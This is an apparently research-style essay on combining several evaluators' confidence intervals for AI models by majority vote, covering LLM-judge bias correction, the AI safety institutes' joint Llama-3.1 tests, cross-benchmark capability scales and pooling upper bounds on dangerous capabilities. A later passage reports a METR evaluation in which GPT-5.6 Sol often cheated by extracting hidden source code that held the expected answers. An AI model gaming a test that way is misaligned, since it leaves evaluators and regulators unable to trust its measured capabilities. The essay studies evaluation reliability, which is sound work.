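Replacing a single judge with a panel removes only part of the bias. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no vote among them could correct those items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. More elaborate ways of combining the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors also persist across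 different model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

The test set-up can have a similar effect. AI agents work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied agent benchmarks on which models had typically been run with only two or three scaffolds. They estimated that adding tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their result concerns rankings, but adding tasks also can't correct an accuracy estimate that is off because the scaffold suits the model badly.

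### Turning a bias into an error the vote can tolerate

Evaluators can correct for a judge's mistakes if people mark some of the responses as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the formula above for the true accuracy:

θ = (score + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.746 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.7, the right answer. In practice, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are estimates, so the interval has to be wider to account for their uncertainty. If people have marked 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, the corrected interval for the 400-prompt test is about 13 points wide instead of 9.

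The evaluators still share an error, but it is now random, and the extra width of each interval allows for it. Suppose five evaluators use this judge and the same 200 human marks but test the model on their own prompts. If the human marks happen to be unrepresentative, all five corrected scores will be off in the same direction. The five errors have a correlation of about 0.34, and the majority vote covers the true accuracy about 99% of the time.

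Simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) support the correction. When judges were right 60% to 80% of the time, intervals from raw scores contained the model's true accuracy far less often than their stated confidence level, unless that accuracy was near 50%, where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. Corrected intervals had close to their stated coverage. For the least accurate judges, however, the formula above gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as those from newer methods.

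The human marks should be on responses from the model under test. Fiedler measured judges by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's responses and 0.09 on another's, so a correction estimated from the first model's responses would have been badly wrong for the second.

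### Checks before an interval gets a vote

Whoever combines the intervals will often have to ask for the necessary details. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public safety disclosures by leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and total cases. None of the disclosures described how the test cases depended on each other. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, with five responses collected per prompt. These figures support an interval for the share of prompts that can produce harm, but not for the share of responses that are harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

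As with weights, the combiner should settle the following rules before seeing where the intervals lie.

1. Recompute the width from the number of prompts. For marks of 0 or 1, σ_b² + μ_w equals *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the expected score. An interval calculated as if the model had answered each prompt once is therefore wide enough for generalised accuracy, provided that the prompts are independent and numerous. For Qwen-Plus, which scored 63.6% on the 99 problems, this gives a width of 19 points. Resampling gave 17.4 and pooling 8.4. If an evaluator reports something close to the pooled width, the combiner can substitute the wider interval without access to the individual responses.

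2. Ask how many templates, passages or repositories the prompts come from, and multiply the width by the square root of the design effect. With fewer than about 20 sources, the ICC should come from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark.

3. For a plain success rate on fewer than a few hundred independent prompts, replace the standard interval with a Wilson interval, which needs only the score and the number of prompts. This also removes intervals of zero width.

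4. If an LLM judge did the marking, ask for its error rates on human-marked responses from this model, and check that the interval includes the uncertainty in those rates. A high level of agreement between the judge and people is no substitute. For many common measures of agreement, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive from raw judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software refuses to make a correction with fewer than 15 human marks.

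5. Have someone re-mark a random selection of prompts to look for errors in the answer key, and put a limit on how far those errors could move the score. If the limit is 3 points, extending a valid 9-point interval by 3 points at each end keeps its coverage at 95% or more, at the price of a width of 15 points. If nobody can defend a limit, the interval has no known error level, and the combiner should count it as worthless when calculating the vote's guarantee.

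## Do the evaluators' intervals describe the same quantity?

An interval can pass all of these checks and still not belong in the vote, because the theorem concerns how many intervals miss a single target quantity. If one evaluator's interval is for a model's accuracy in algebra and another's is for its accuracy in geometry, the intervals have no common target, and the guarantee of 1 − 2α does not apply. The same problem arises if one evaluator reports benchmark accuracy and another reports generalised accuracy.

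### Two meanings of "correlated benchmarks"

When AI researchers call two benchmarks correlated, they usually mean that models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The ρ in the earlier calculations is instead the correlation between two evaluators' errors in testing a single model.

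To keep the two apart, write the score of model *m* on benchmark A as

score(*m*, A) = θ(*m*, A) + error(*m*, A),

where θ(*m*, A) is the model's true accuracy on A. Correlation across models compares θ(*m*, A) with θ(*m*, B) as *m* runs through many models. Correlation of errors compares error(*m*, A) with error(*m*, B) for one fixed model. The majority vote tolerates any correlation of errors, but it needs θ(*m*, A) and θ(*m*, B) to be equal, and neither correlation can show that. If every model were exactly 15 points less accurate on B than on A, the correlation across models would be perfect and the two targets would never coincide.

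Two real benchmarks can rank models in almost the same order and still give the same model very different scores. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on five mathematics benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two sets of competition problems, τ was 0.99, and the orders were identical except for one tie. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 49.4% on OlympiadBench and 34.8% on OmniMath. Even with only 600 questions on each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 points. The gap also varies between models, and Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B did slightly better on OmniMath (10.4% against 8.1%). For MATH-500 and a set of problems from the AMC school competitions, τ was 0.88, and the best model scored 87.0% on MATH-500 and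 67.2% on the AMC problems.

Two benchmarks may correlate highly across models without testing the same skill. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 models and 89 benchmarks and found high correlations almost everywhere. Part of the agreement came from question format and benchmark family. The history questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, agreed more closely with MMLU's chemistry questions than with another history benchmark.

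### Three institutes test one model

Evaluators can use the same benchmark and still estimate different quantities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot exercise from autumn 2024, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their first results still differed by more than 5 points.

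The US and UK institutes report a ± figure with their scores but don't say what it means. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard formula gives a standard error of 0.61 points for the UK score and 0.51 for the US score. The reported figures are 0.6 and 0.5, so they are almost certainly single standard errors, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far. Singapore's scores have no ± figure, so its intervals below are calculated with the same formula and assume that its team also ran all 1,319 questions.

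| Institute | GSM8K score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 94.8% | 93.6% to 96.0% |
| US | 96.4% | 95.4% to 97.4% |
| Singapore, first result | 89.9% | 88.3% to 91.5% |
| Singapore, after debugging | 96.2% | 95.2% to 97.2% |

The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted the final answer from a response. Singapore's first interval may have been valid for the model's score under the software and limits it used, but the other two institutes were estimating a different quantity.

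With Singapore's corrected result, the majority-vote set is 95.2% to 97.2%. With its first result, and assuming that the other two scores stayed the same, the set is 95.4% to 96.0%. This set is 0.6 points wide, while the narrowest of the three input intervals is 2 points wide. Singapore's first interval overlaps neither of the others, so only values in both the UK's and the US's intervals get two votes. Singapore's error makes the merged result look far more precise, and the resulting set excludes both the US score of 96.4% and Singapore's corrected score of 96.2%.

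The guarantee still holds in a weaker form. If one of the three intervals is worthless, the vote fails when either of the other two misses, so its coverage is at least 90%, provided the UK and the US were estimating the same quantity. A reader who sees only "95.4% to 96.0%" is unlikely to suspect that the guarantee is weaker. When intervals of equal width share a value, the merged set has that same width, so a merged set much narrower than every input suggests that the evaluators disagree.

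### An empty set as a test

The second benchmark was SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The institutes deliberately used different prompts for it. The score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. With 11,873 questions, the printed ± figures again match one standard error, and the interval for Singapore was again calculated.

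| Institute | Prompting | F1 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | no examples, basic instructions | 73.3% | 72.5% to 74.1% |
| Singapore | four examples, basic instructions | 77.5% | 76.7% to 78.3% |
| US | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7% | 82.1% to 83.3% |

No two of these intervals overlap, so the majority-vote set is empty. Three valid 95% intervals with a common target produce an empty set at most 7.5% of the time, so an empty set can serve as a test of whether the intervals are valid and share a target. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the combiner can use 96.7% intervals with three evaluators or 97% intervals with five.

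The same reasoning gives a p-value. We raise the confidence level of all the intervals together, which widens them, until the majority-vote set is no longer empty. If each interval's error level is *a* at that point, the p-value for three evaluators is 1.5*a*. On SQuAD2.0, the UK's and Singapore's intervals first touch when each extends about 5.4 standard errors from its score. If the bell curve is accurate that far from its centre, the p-value is below one in a million.

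False alarms should be much rarer in practice than the 7.5% limit. If three evaluators had independent, normally distributed errors and the same target, the chance that no two of their 95% intervals overlapped would be less than one in ten million. When evaluators use the same questions, their errors are positively correlated, which makes this even rarer.

An empty set may mean that the evaluators have different targets or that their intervals are too narrow, and the test can't distinguish between the two. On SQuAD2.0 the cause is clear, because the institutes chose different prompts to see how much this would matter. The test would have been more useful on the first GSM8K results, where nobody had planned the difference, but it doesn't detect the difference there because the UK's and the US's intervals overlap.

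A stricter check catches that case. By the Bonferroni inequality, *K* valid intervals with the same target fail to share a common value in at most *K*α of repetitions. With three evaluators, keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% requires 98.3% intervals. At that level, the interval for Singapore's first result is 87.9% to 91.9% and the UK's is 93.4% to 96.2%, so they still don't overlap. The check is worth running alongside the vote because it can detect disagreement from one evaluator out of three, which the vote is designed to tolerate.

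### Why agreement proves little

Evaluators can have different targets even when the majority-vote set is non-empty. Suppose three evaluators each use their own 400 prompts, and because their set-ups differ, the model's true accuracy is 65% for the first, 70% for the second and 75% for the third. Each interval is about 9 points wide. The set is empty only when no two intervals overlap, which happens in about one repetition in a thousand, so checking for an empty set almost never detects the 10-point spread. The vote usually returns an interval centred near 70%, which contains the first evaluator's true value of 65% at most 41% of the time.

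The three intervals may describe different quantities even on GSM8K after debugging, where they all include the values from 95.4% to 96.0%. The UK's score implies 69 wrong answers and the US score about 48. Both institutes used the same questions, so their results could be compared question by question. They did not publish results for single questions, but suppose the model failed 30 questions in both set-ups. It would then have failed another 39 only in the UK's set-up and 18 only in the US set-up. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The intervals can overlap despite this difference because each one allows for chance variation in which 1,319 questions were drawn, even though both institutes had the same questions.

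A shared mistake also produces agreement. If all three institutes had used the software that misread some answers, their intervals would have clustered around 90%, and both checks would have passed.

### Widening the intervals when the targets differ a little

If the targets differ by a limited amount, the vote can be repaired. Let θₖ be the quantity that evaluator *k*'s interval is for, and suppose that every θₖ lies within δ of some reference quantity θ. The steps are:

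1. Evaluator *k*'s interval, from *L*ₖ to *U*ₖ, contains θₖ with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever it does, θ lies between *L*ₖ − δ and *U*ₖ + δ, because θ is at most δ away from θₖ.
3. The widened interval therefore contains θ with probability at least 1 − α.
4. All the widened intervals now have the same target, so the majority vote over them contains θ with probability at least 1 − 2α.

Two evaluators' targets can be up to 2δ apart if they lie on opposite sides of θ. If every two targets are known to differ by at most δ, any of them can serve as θ, and the merged set covers whichever one the reader cares about. The limit can also vary by evaluator, with a small δₖ for an evaluator who followed the agreed set-up closely and a large δₖ for one who did not.

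With δ = 5 points, the SQuAD2.0 intervals become 67.5% to 79.1% for the UK, 71.7% to 83.3% for Singapore and 77.1% to 88.3% for the US. The majority-vote set is 71.7% to 83.3%, with a guaranteed coverage of 92.5%. It is 11.6 points wide, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 points for the original intervals. Nearly all of that width comes from δ, so testing the model on more questions would hardly narrow the set.

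The combiner has to widen the intervals before the vote, because widening an empty set leaves it empty. The combiner also has to justify δ with evidence other than the intervals. Someone who instead chose the smallest δ that gives an answer would stop at 1.3 points, where the UK's and Singapore's widened intervals touch, and would report a score of exactly 75.4%.

θ also needs a clear definition. For SQuAD2.0, it might be the model's score under a standard prompt that all three institutes consider reasonable, if each is confident that using its own prompt instead changes the score by no more than 5 points. A regulator who wants to know the highest score the model can achieve has a different target, and the score under the UK's basic prompt may be far below it.

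Published comparisons suggest that 5 points is not a cautious choice. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The comparison ignores sampling error, which may explain some of these gaps. But according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with one standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own coding tool. Even if the reference value were halfway between the two, δ would need to be 4.75. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists two published MMLU scores, 14.9 points apart, for the same copy of LLaMA-65B, an early open model.

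Some gaps are too large for any δ to be useful. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. One benchmark's software cut off each response at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced a line break before giving any answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. A fault like that calls for a correction, as in Singapore's case, while a δ is better suited to differences between defensible choices. When Berriche and colleagues compared ways of prompting on the same questions, the typical model's scores varied by 7 points, and one model's by 40.

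Evaluators can measure such effects before they report. In the later joint exercise on AI agents, each institute varied different settings after the common baseline runs. Seah and colleagues report that doubling the limit on the length of each attempt produced almost no more successes, so an evaluator with the higher limit would have needed hardly any δ for the two models tested. A higher temperature lowered one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's, so a δ measured on one model may be wrong for another.

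### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

When evaluators use different benchmarks, the gaps are often too large for a δ in percentage points. Statisticians in education face the same difficulty when students sit different exams, and they solve it by estimating each student's ability and each exam's difficulty on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model with capability *C* has an expected score of

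*s* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *a*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises beyond that. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 published scores. The link between benchmarks comes from models that were tested on several of them, so they left out models with three or fewer results. The scale has no natural zero or unit. They fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

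Solving the formula for *C* turns a benchmark score into an estimate of capability:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/*a*.

In principle, evaluators with different benchmarks could all convert their intervals in this way and then vote. But *D* and *a* are themselves estimates. Their uncertainty, called linking error, has to go into every interval. If the slope is known, the variance of the estimated capability is approximately

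1/(*a*²*ns*(1 − *s*)) + (standard error of *D*)²,

where *n* is the number of prompts. Uncertainty about the slope adds a further term, which grows as the score moves away from 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2 and a difficulty *D* of 2.0, with a standard error of 0.15 on *D*. A model that scores 70% on 400 prompts then has an estimated capability of 2.42. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 2.32 to 2.53, and adding the linking error widens it to 2.11 to 2.74. With 10,000 prompts, the interval would be almost as wide, because more prompts don't reduce the uncertainty in *D*. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so the 400-prompt interval with linking error extends about seven months of progress in either direction.

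If five evaluators use this benchmark and leave out the linking error, each interval covers the true capability only about half the time, and a majority vote over the five covers it only 52% of the time. If they include the linking error, their errors have a correlation of about 0.88, but the majority vote still works well.

Linking error is hard to quantify. Ho and colleagues report error bars that show how far a value can move before the fit becomes 5% worse, but nobody knows what coverage such a range has. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version of the index with Bayesian uncertainty estimates, whose coverage over repeated studies depends on whether the underlying statistical model is right. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index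 for AI services, limits the problem by first fitting ten well-covered anchor benchmarks alone, so that sparse data from recent benchmarks can't distort the scale.

Two scales with similar names may not measure the same quantity either. The capability values depend on which benchmarks go into the fit, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. *Messier* (2026) built a scale of this kind from other public data and compared it with Epoch AI's for 74 models. The two scales ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but that doesn't make their values comparable.

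### Is one number enough?

The formula assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. If it doesn't, a model's coding and vision scores give different values of *C*, and the evaluators are again estimating different quantities. Ho and colleagues found that their formula predicted scores well on most benchmarks but underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and Google's Gemini models on a benchmark about locating images. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension explains most of the data, and the main remaining pattern is the profile of scores typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

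*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the most careful test so far, found evidence for both answers. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations with complete results on twelve benchmarks, all run by one independent tester. A standard statistical criterion indicated only one common factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. But the three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out economic benchmark, which imitates paid work, somewhat better than a simple average of its other scores did. They explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

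Percentages of explained variance are little help in deciding whether intervals for one model can be merged, because they depend on how much the models in the study differ. Suppose true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models. If a scale explains 81% of that variance, its predictions are still typically off by 20 × √0.19 = 8.7 points, almost twice the 4.5-point margin in the 400-prompt chemistry test. In a more extreme case, Berriche and colleagues found that a single component explained 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks, yet two pairs of nearly identical tasks ranked the ten models very differently (τ = 0.29 and 0.24). The main reason was that one benchmark gave partial credit or accepted alternative names for the same thing and the other did not.

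*The Price of Intelligence* allows a rough calculation of how much wider an interval must be to cover general capability rather than one benchmark score. In its one-number model, scores deviate from the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.449 on the log-odds scale, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). For a score of 70% on 400 prompts, sampling error on that scale is only 0.11. An interval for general capability that allows for the full deviation is as wide as a score interval from 49% to 85%. A majority vote over such intervals would keep its guarantee, but the merged set would usually be about as wide as they are. Evaluators who want a precise answer would do better to agree beforehand on one benchmark, one scoring rule and one set-up.

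## Can upper bounds on a dangerous capability be pooled by vote?

For a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, a regulator mainly needs the top end of each interval. Suppose experts agree that a model is dangerous if it can solve 10% or more of a class of tasks. True rates of 1% and 3% then lead to the same decision, so the regulator only needs to know whether the rate could be as high as 10%. Evaluators can address this with an upper bound, a one-sided confidence limit that the target quantity exceeds with probability at most α. For the chemistry score of 70% on 400 prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 73.8%. The top end of the two-sided 95% interval was higher, at 74.5%, because it is a 97.5% upper bound.

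### The vote returns a middle bound

An upper bound of 7% is the same as an interval from 0% to 7%, so upper bounds can be pooled by majority vote like other intervals. Suppose five evaluators report upper bounds of 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 15%. Every value from 0% to 7% lies in at least three of the five intervals, and anything above 7% lies in at most two. The pooled upper bound is therefore 7%, the median of the five.

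With an odd number of evaluators *K*, a value needs (*K* + 1)/2 votes, and the highest value with that many votes is the median of the upper bounds. With an even number, a value needs *K*/2 + 1 votes, and the highest such value is the lower of the two middle bounds. For two evaluators, this is the lower of their two bounds.

The same guarantees hold for upper bounds. If each evaluator reports a 95% bound, the combined bound has coverage of at least 92.5% for three evaluators, 91.7% for five and 90% for any even number.

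Upper bounds also hide severe disagreement between evaluators. When two-sided intervals disagree badly, their majority-vote set can be empty, which warns of a problem. One-sided intervals all contain 0%, so their majority-vote set is never empty. For example, bounds of 2%, 3% and 60% give a merged bound of 3%, which shows no trace of the disagreement.

### How many evaluators must clear the model?

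A regulator can turn the bounds into a decision by clearing the model if at least *m* of the *K* evaluators report a bound below the danger threshold. Wrongly clearing the model means that its true capability is at or above the threshold. In that case, every bound below the threshold is also below the true capability, so it is a miss. At least *m* evaluators must therefore miss at once. The expected number of misses is at most *K*α, and Markov's inequality limits the probability of wrongly clearing the model to

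*K*α/*m*.

This holds however the evaluators' results depend on one another, provided that all the evaluators are bounding the same quantity. For five evaluators with 95% bounds, it gives the limits below. The last column shows the confidence level each evaluator would need for a limit of 5%.

| Evaluators who must clear the model | Limit under arbitrary dependence | Limit if independent | Level needed for a 5% limit |
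|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 25% | 22.6% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 12.5% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.3% | 0.12% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 6.25% | 0.003% | 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 0.00003% | 95% |

The three-of-five rule is the majority vote, since at least three bounds are below the threshold exactly when the median bound is. A developer who commissions five reports and cites only the most favourable one is using the one-of-five rule, whose error rate can be five times each report's stated level.

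The regulator must choose *m* before the results arrive. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018) describes the rule in its original form, as Rüger's rule for p-values, and an extension by Hommel that allows the choice to wait. The extension divides each bound's allowed error rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*, which is 2.28 for five evaluators. To keep the limit at 5%, the regulator could clear the model if all five 97.8% bounds are below the threshold, or at least three 98.7% bounds are, or at least one 99.6% bound is.

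Stricter rules also hold back more safe models. Suppose a model is safe and each evaluator's bound falls below the threshold 80% of the time. If the evaluators are independent, the three-of-five rule clears the model 94% of the time and the five-of-five rule 33%. If they all grade the same responses with the same key, both rules clear it 80% of the time.

### When nobody sees a success

Tests of dangerous capabilities sometimes end without a single success. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails all of *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

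1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 prompts, the bound is 2.95%. Now suppose three evaluators each run a suite of 100 prompts and see no successes. Someone who combines the results has several options:

| Method | Upper bound | Guaranteed coverage | Needs independent suites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 300 prompts | 0.99% | 95% | yes |
| Majority vote over 95% bounds | 2.95% | 92.5% | no |
| Majority vote over 96.7% bounds | 3.34% | 95% | no |
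| Largest of the 95% bounds | 2.95% | 95% | no |

Pooling gives a bound of 0.99%, only a third as high, but it is unjustified if the three suites reuse the same 100 prompts. If the evaluators also graded the same responses, there are only 100 observations. A model with a true success rate just above 0.99% would fail all of them 37% of the time, so the pooled bound's error level would be 37% instead of 5%. If each evaluator collected new responses to the shared prompts, 0.99% would be a valid bound for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy.

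All three bounds are equal here, so the majority vote and the largest bound give the same number. But the largest bound has the stronger guarantee, because it rules out a value only when all three evaluators do.

Voting also can't establish that a harm is very rare. If each evaluator runs 100 prompts, the merged 95% upper bound can't fall below 2.95%, no matter how many evaluators vote. A bound of 1% requires 299 independent prompts, a bound of 0.1% about 3,000, and a bound of 0.001% about 300,000. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum and argues that developers need evidence other than benchmarks for sufficiently rare harms.

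Real suites of very hard tasks can be tiny. The security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successes in the hardest class, Elite. That class had only seven challenges, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model. If we treat those seven as random draws from all challenges of that difficulty, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 35%.

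A result of zero applies only to the model tested. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

### The evaluator who finds what the others missed

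A serious objection to voting on dangerous capabilities is that the majority can outvote the one evaluator who found the danger. Suppose four evaluators use simple prompts, and the model's true success rate in their set-ups is 2%. The fifth spends weeks building better tools, which raise the true rate to 20%. If each evaluator tests 400 prompts, the first four will typically report upper bounds near 3.6% and the fifth about 24%. If the danger threshold is 10%, the majority clears the model. This would happen in nearly every repetition, even though all five bounds are correct for their own set-ups.

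The theorem on majority voting doesn't apply here because the evaluators have different targets. For a regulator who wants to know what the model can do in capable hands, the fifth evaluator's result is the relevant one, and the other four are evidence only that simpler methods don't work. Kaur makes the related point that a reproducible harmful result shows the model is capable of it, whereas a clean result is almost no evidence about whether some other method would succeed.

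The natural target is the best performance under any tested elicitation. For this target, the largest upper bound has the full coverage of 1 − α under arbitrary dependence. The proof is short:

1. Let θₖ be the model's true performance under evaluator *k*'s elicitation, and let θ_max be the largest of these values.
2. Some evaluator *j* has θⱼ = θ_max. Nobody needs to know who it is, but it has to be settled by the model and the set-ups, and not by chance in the data.
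3. The largest of all the bounds is at least as high as evaluator *j*'s bound.
4. The largest bound can therefore be below θ_max only if evaluator *j*'s bound is below θⱼ.
5. This happens with probability at most α.

Only one evaluator's error enters the calculation, so the number of evaluators doesn't matter. In the example, the largest bound is about 24%, and the regulator doesn't clear the model.

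Medical statisticians apply the same result to lower limits. Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, consider drug trials in which doctors disagree about how to rank the outcomes. They compute a lower limit for the drug's benefit under each acceptable ranking and report the smallest limit, which covers the smallest true benefit without any correction for the number of rankings. They also warn against picking the most extreme estimate and using its limit alone, which applies to upper bounds too. If one evaluator sees 100 successes on 1,000 prompts and another sees 4 on 50, the first has the higher score (10% against 8%), but the second has the higher upper bound (about 17% against 12%).

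The underlying idea is the intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. To claim that several statements are all true, an analyst tests each one at level α and makes the claim only if every test succeeds. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the probability of a false claim can reach α exactly. For an AI model, this would happen if its capability were right at the danger threshold under one set-up and all the other evaluators were certain to place it below the threshold. Evaluators therefore can't relax their individual error levels just because all of them must agree.

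This approach also works when the evaluators measure different things. Each suite can have its own danger threshold, and the regulator clears the model only if every bound is below the threshold for its suite. If the model is truly at or above the threshold on any suite, the regulator clears it with probability at most α. A majority vote over unrelated suites does not guarantee this.

The drawback is that this approach can be too cautious. In simulations by Li and colleagues with six analyses and an error level of 2.5%, the test made a false claim about 2.5% of the time when only one analysis was slightly unfavourable, but less than 1% of the time when all six had exactly zero benefit. Likewise, if five independent evaluators all elicit the same performance, the largest of their bounds is higher than necessary.

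### One bad bound can block everything

The argument for voting is that one faulty evaluator can inflate the largest upper bound, however carefully the others work. An evaluator can report a very high bound for a harmless model if its grader accepts wrong answers or if the test answers leaked into the model's training data. A majority vote among five evaluators can still give a low bound when one of them makes such a mistake.

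One scoring decision can greatly affect a result, as in an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an independent testing organisation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
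|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If four evaluators followed the standard method and a fifth counted cheating as success, the largest bound would be useless and the vote would return a bound near 40 hours. But if three evaluators each treated cheating differently, the median bound would be at least 270 hours, so the vote would not help either. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

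An evaluator with a small suite can also inflate the maximum without making a mistake. An evaluator who runs seven tasks and sees no successes has to report an upper bound of 35%, even if four others have run 400 tasks each. The proof requires only one valid bound for each elicitation, so if that evaluator used the same elicitation as one of the others, the combiner can drop the small suite without losing coverage, as long as the combiner decides to do so before seeing the results.

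The choice between the rules therefore depends on how many evaluators are likely to have brought out the best performance. Suppose *g* of the *K* evaluators did. The other *K* − *g* may clear a dangerous model without any bad luck, so *m* clearances require at least *m* − (*K* − *g*) misses among the *g*. If that number is positive, the probability of wrongly clearing the model is at most

*g*α/(*m* − *K* + *g*).

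With five evaluators and 95% bounds, the limits are:

| Evaluators who bring out the best performance | 3 of 5 must clear | 4 of 5 must clear | 5 of 5 must clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% | 6.25% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 2 | no guarantee | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 5% |

A majority vote is reasonable when the evaluators have agreed on one set-up and the main worry is that one of them has made a grading mistake. When they have deliberately tried different ways to elicit the capability, only the five-of-five rule protects against overlooking a success that only one evaluator could produce. The four-of-five rule tolerates one inflated bound, but it works only if at least two evaluators found the best method.

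With enough evaluators, a regulator can use both methods. Suppose nine evaluators work in three groups, and each group uses a different elicitation. The regulator takes the median bound within each group and then the largest of the three medians. By the proof above, only the group with the best elicitation matters, and its median has at least 92.5% coverage. If one evaluator in that group is faulty, coverage is still at least 90%. One inflated bound in each group isn't enough to block clearance.

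With fewer evaluators, investigating a high bound is better than outvoting it. The other evaluators can rerun the successful set-up and read the transcripts. If the success was a grading error, the evaluator who reported the bound can correct it, but if the success was real, the votes of evaluators who never tried that set-up are irrelevant.

### What none of the evaluators brought out

Even the largest bound covers only the elicitation methods that evaluators tried. OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-6 Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because further training, longer attempts or different tools might reveal greater capabilities. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests models at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound of capabilities". Both phrases refer to elicitation, not confidence limits. A 95% upper bound can easily lie below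 what the model could do with better tools.

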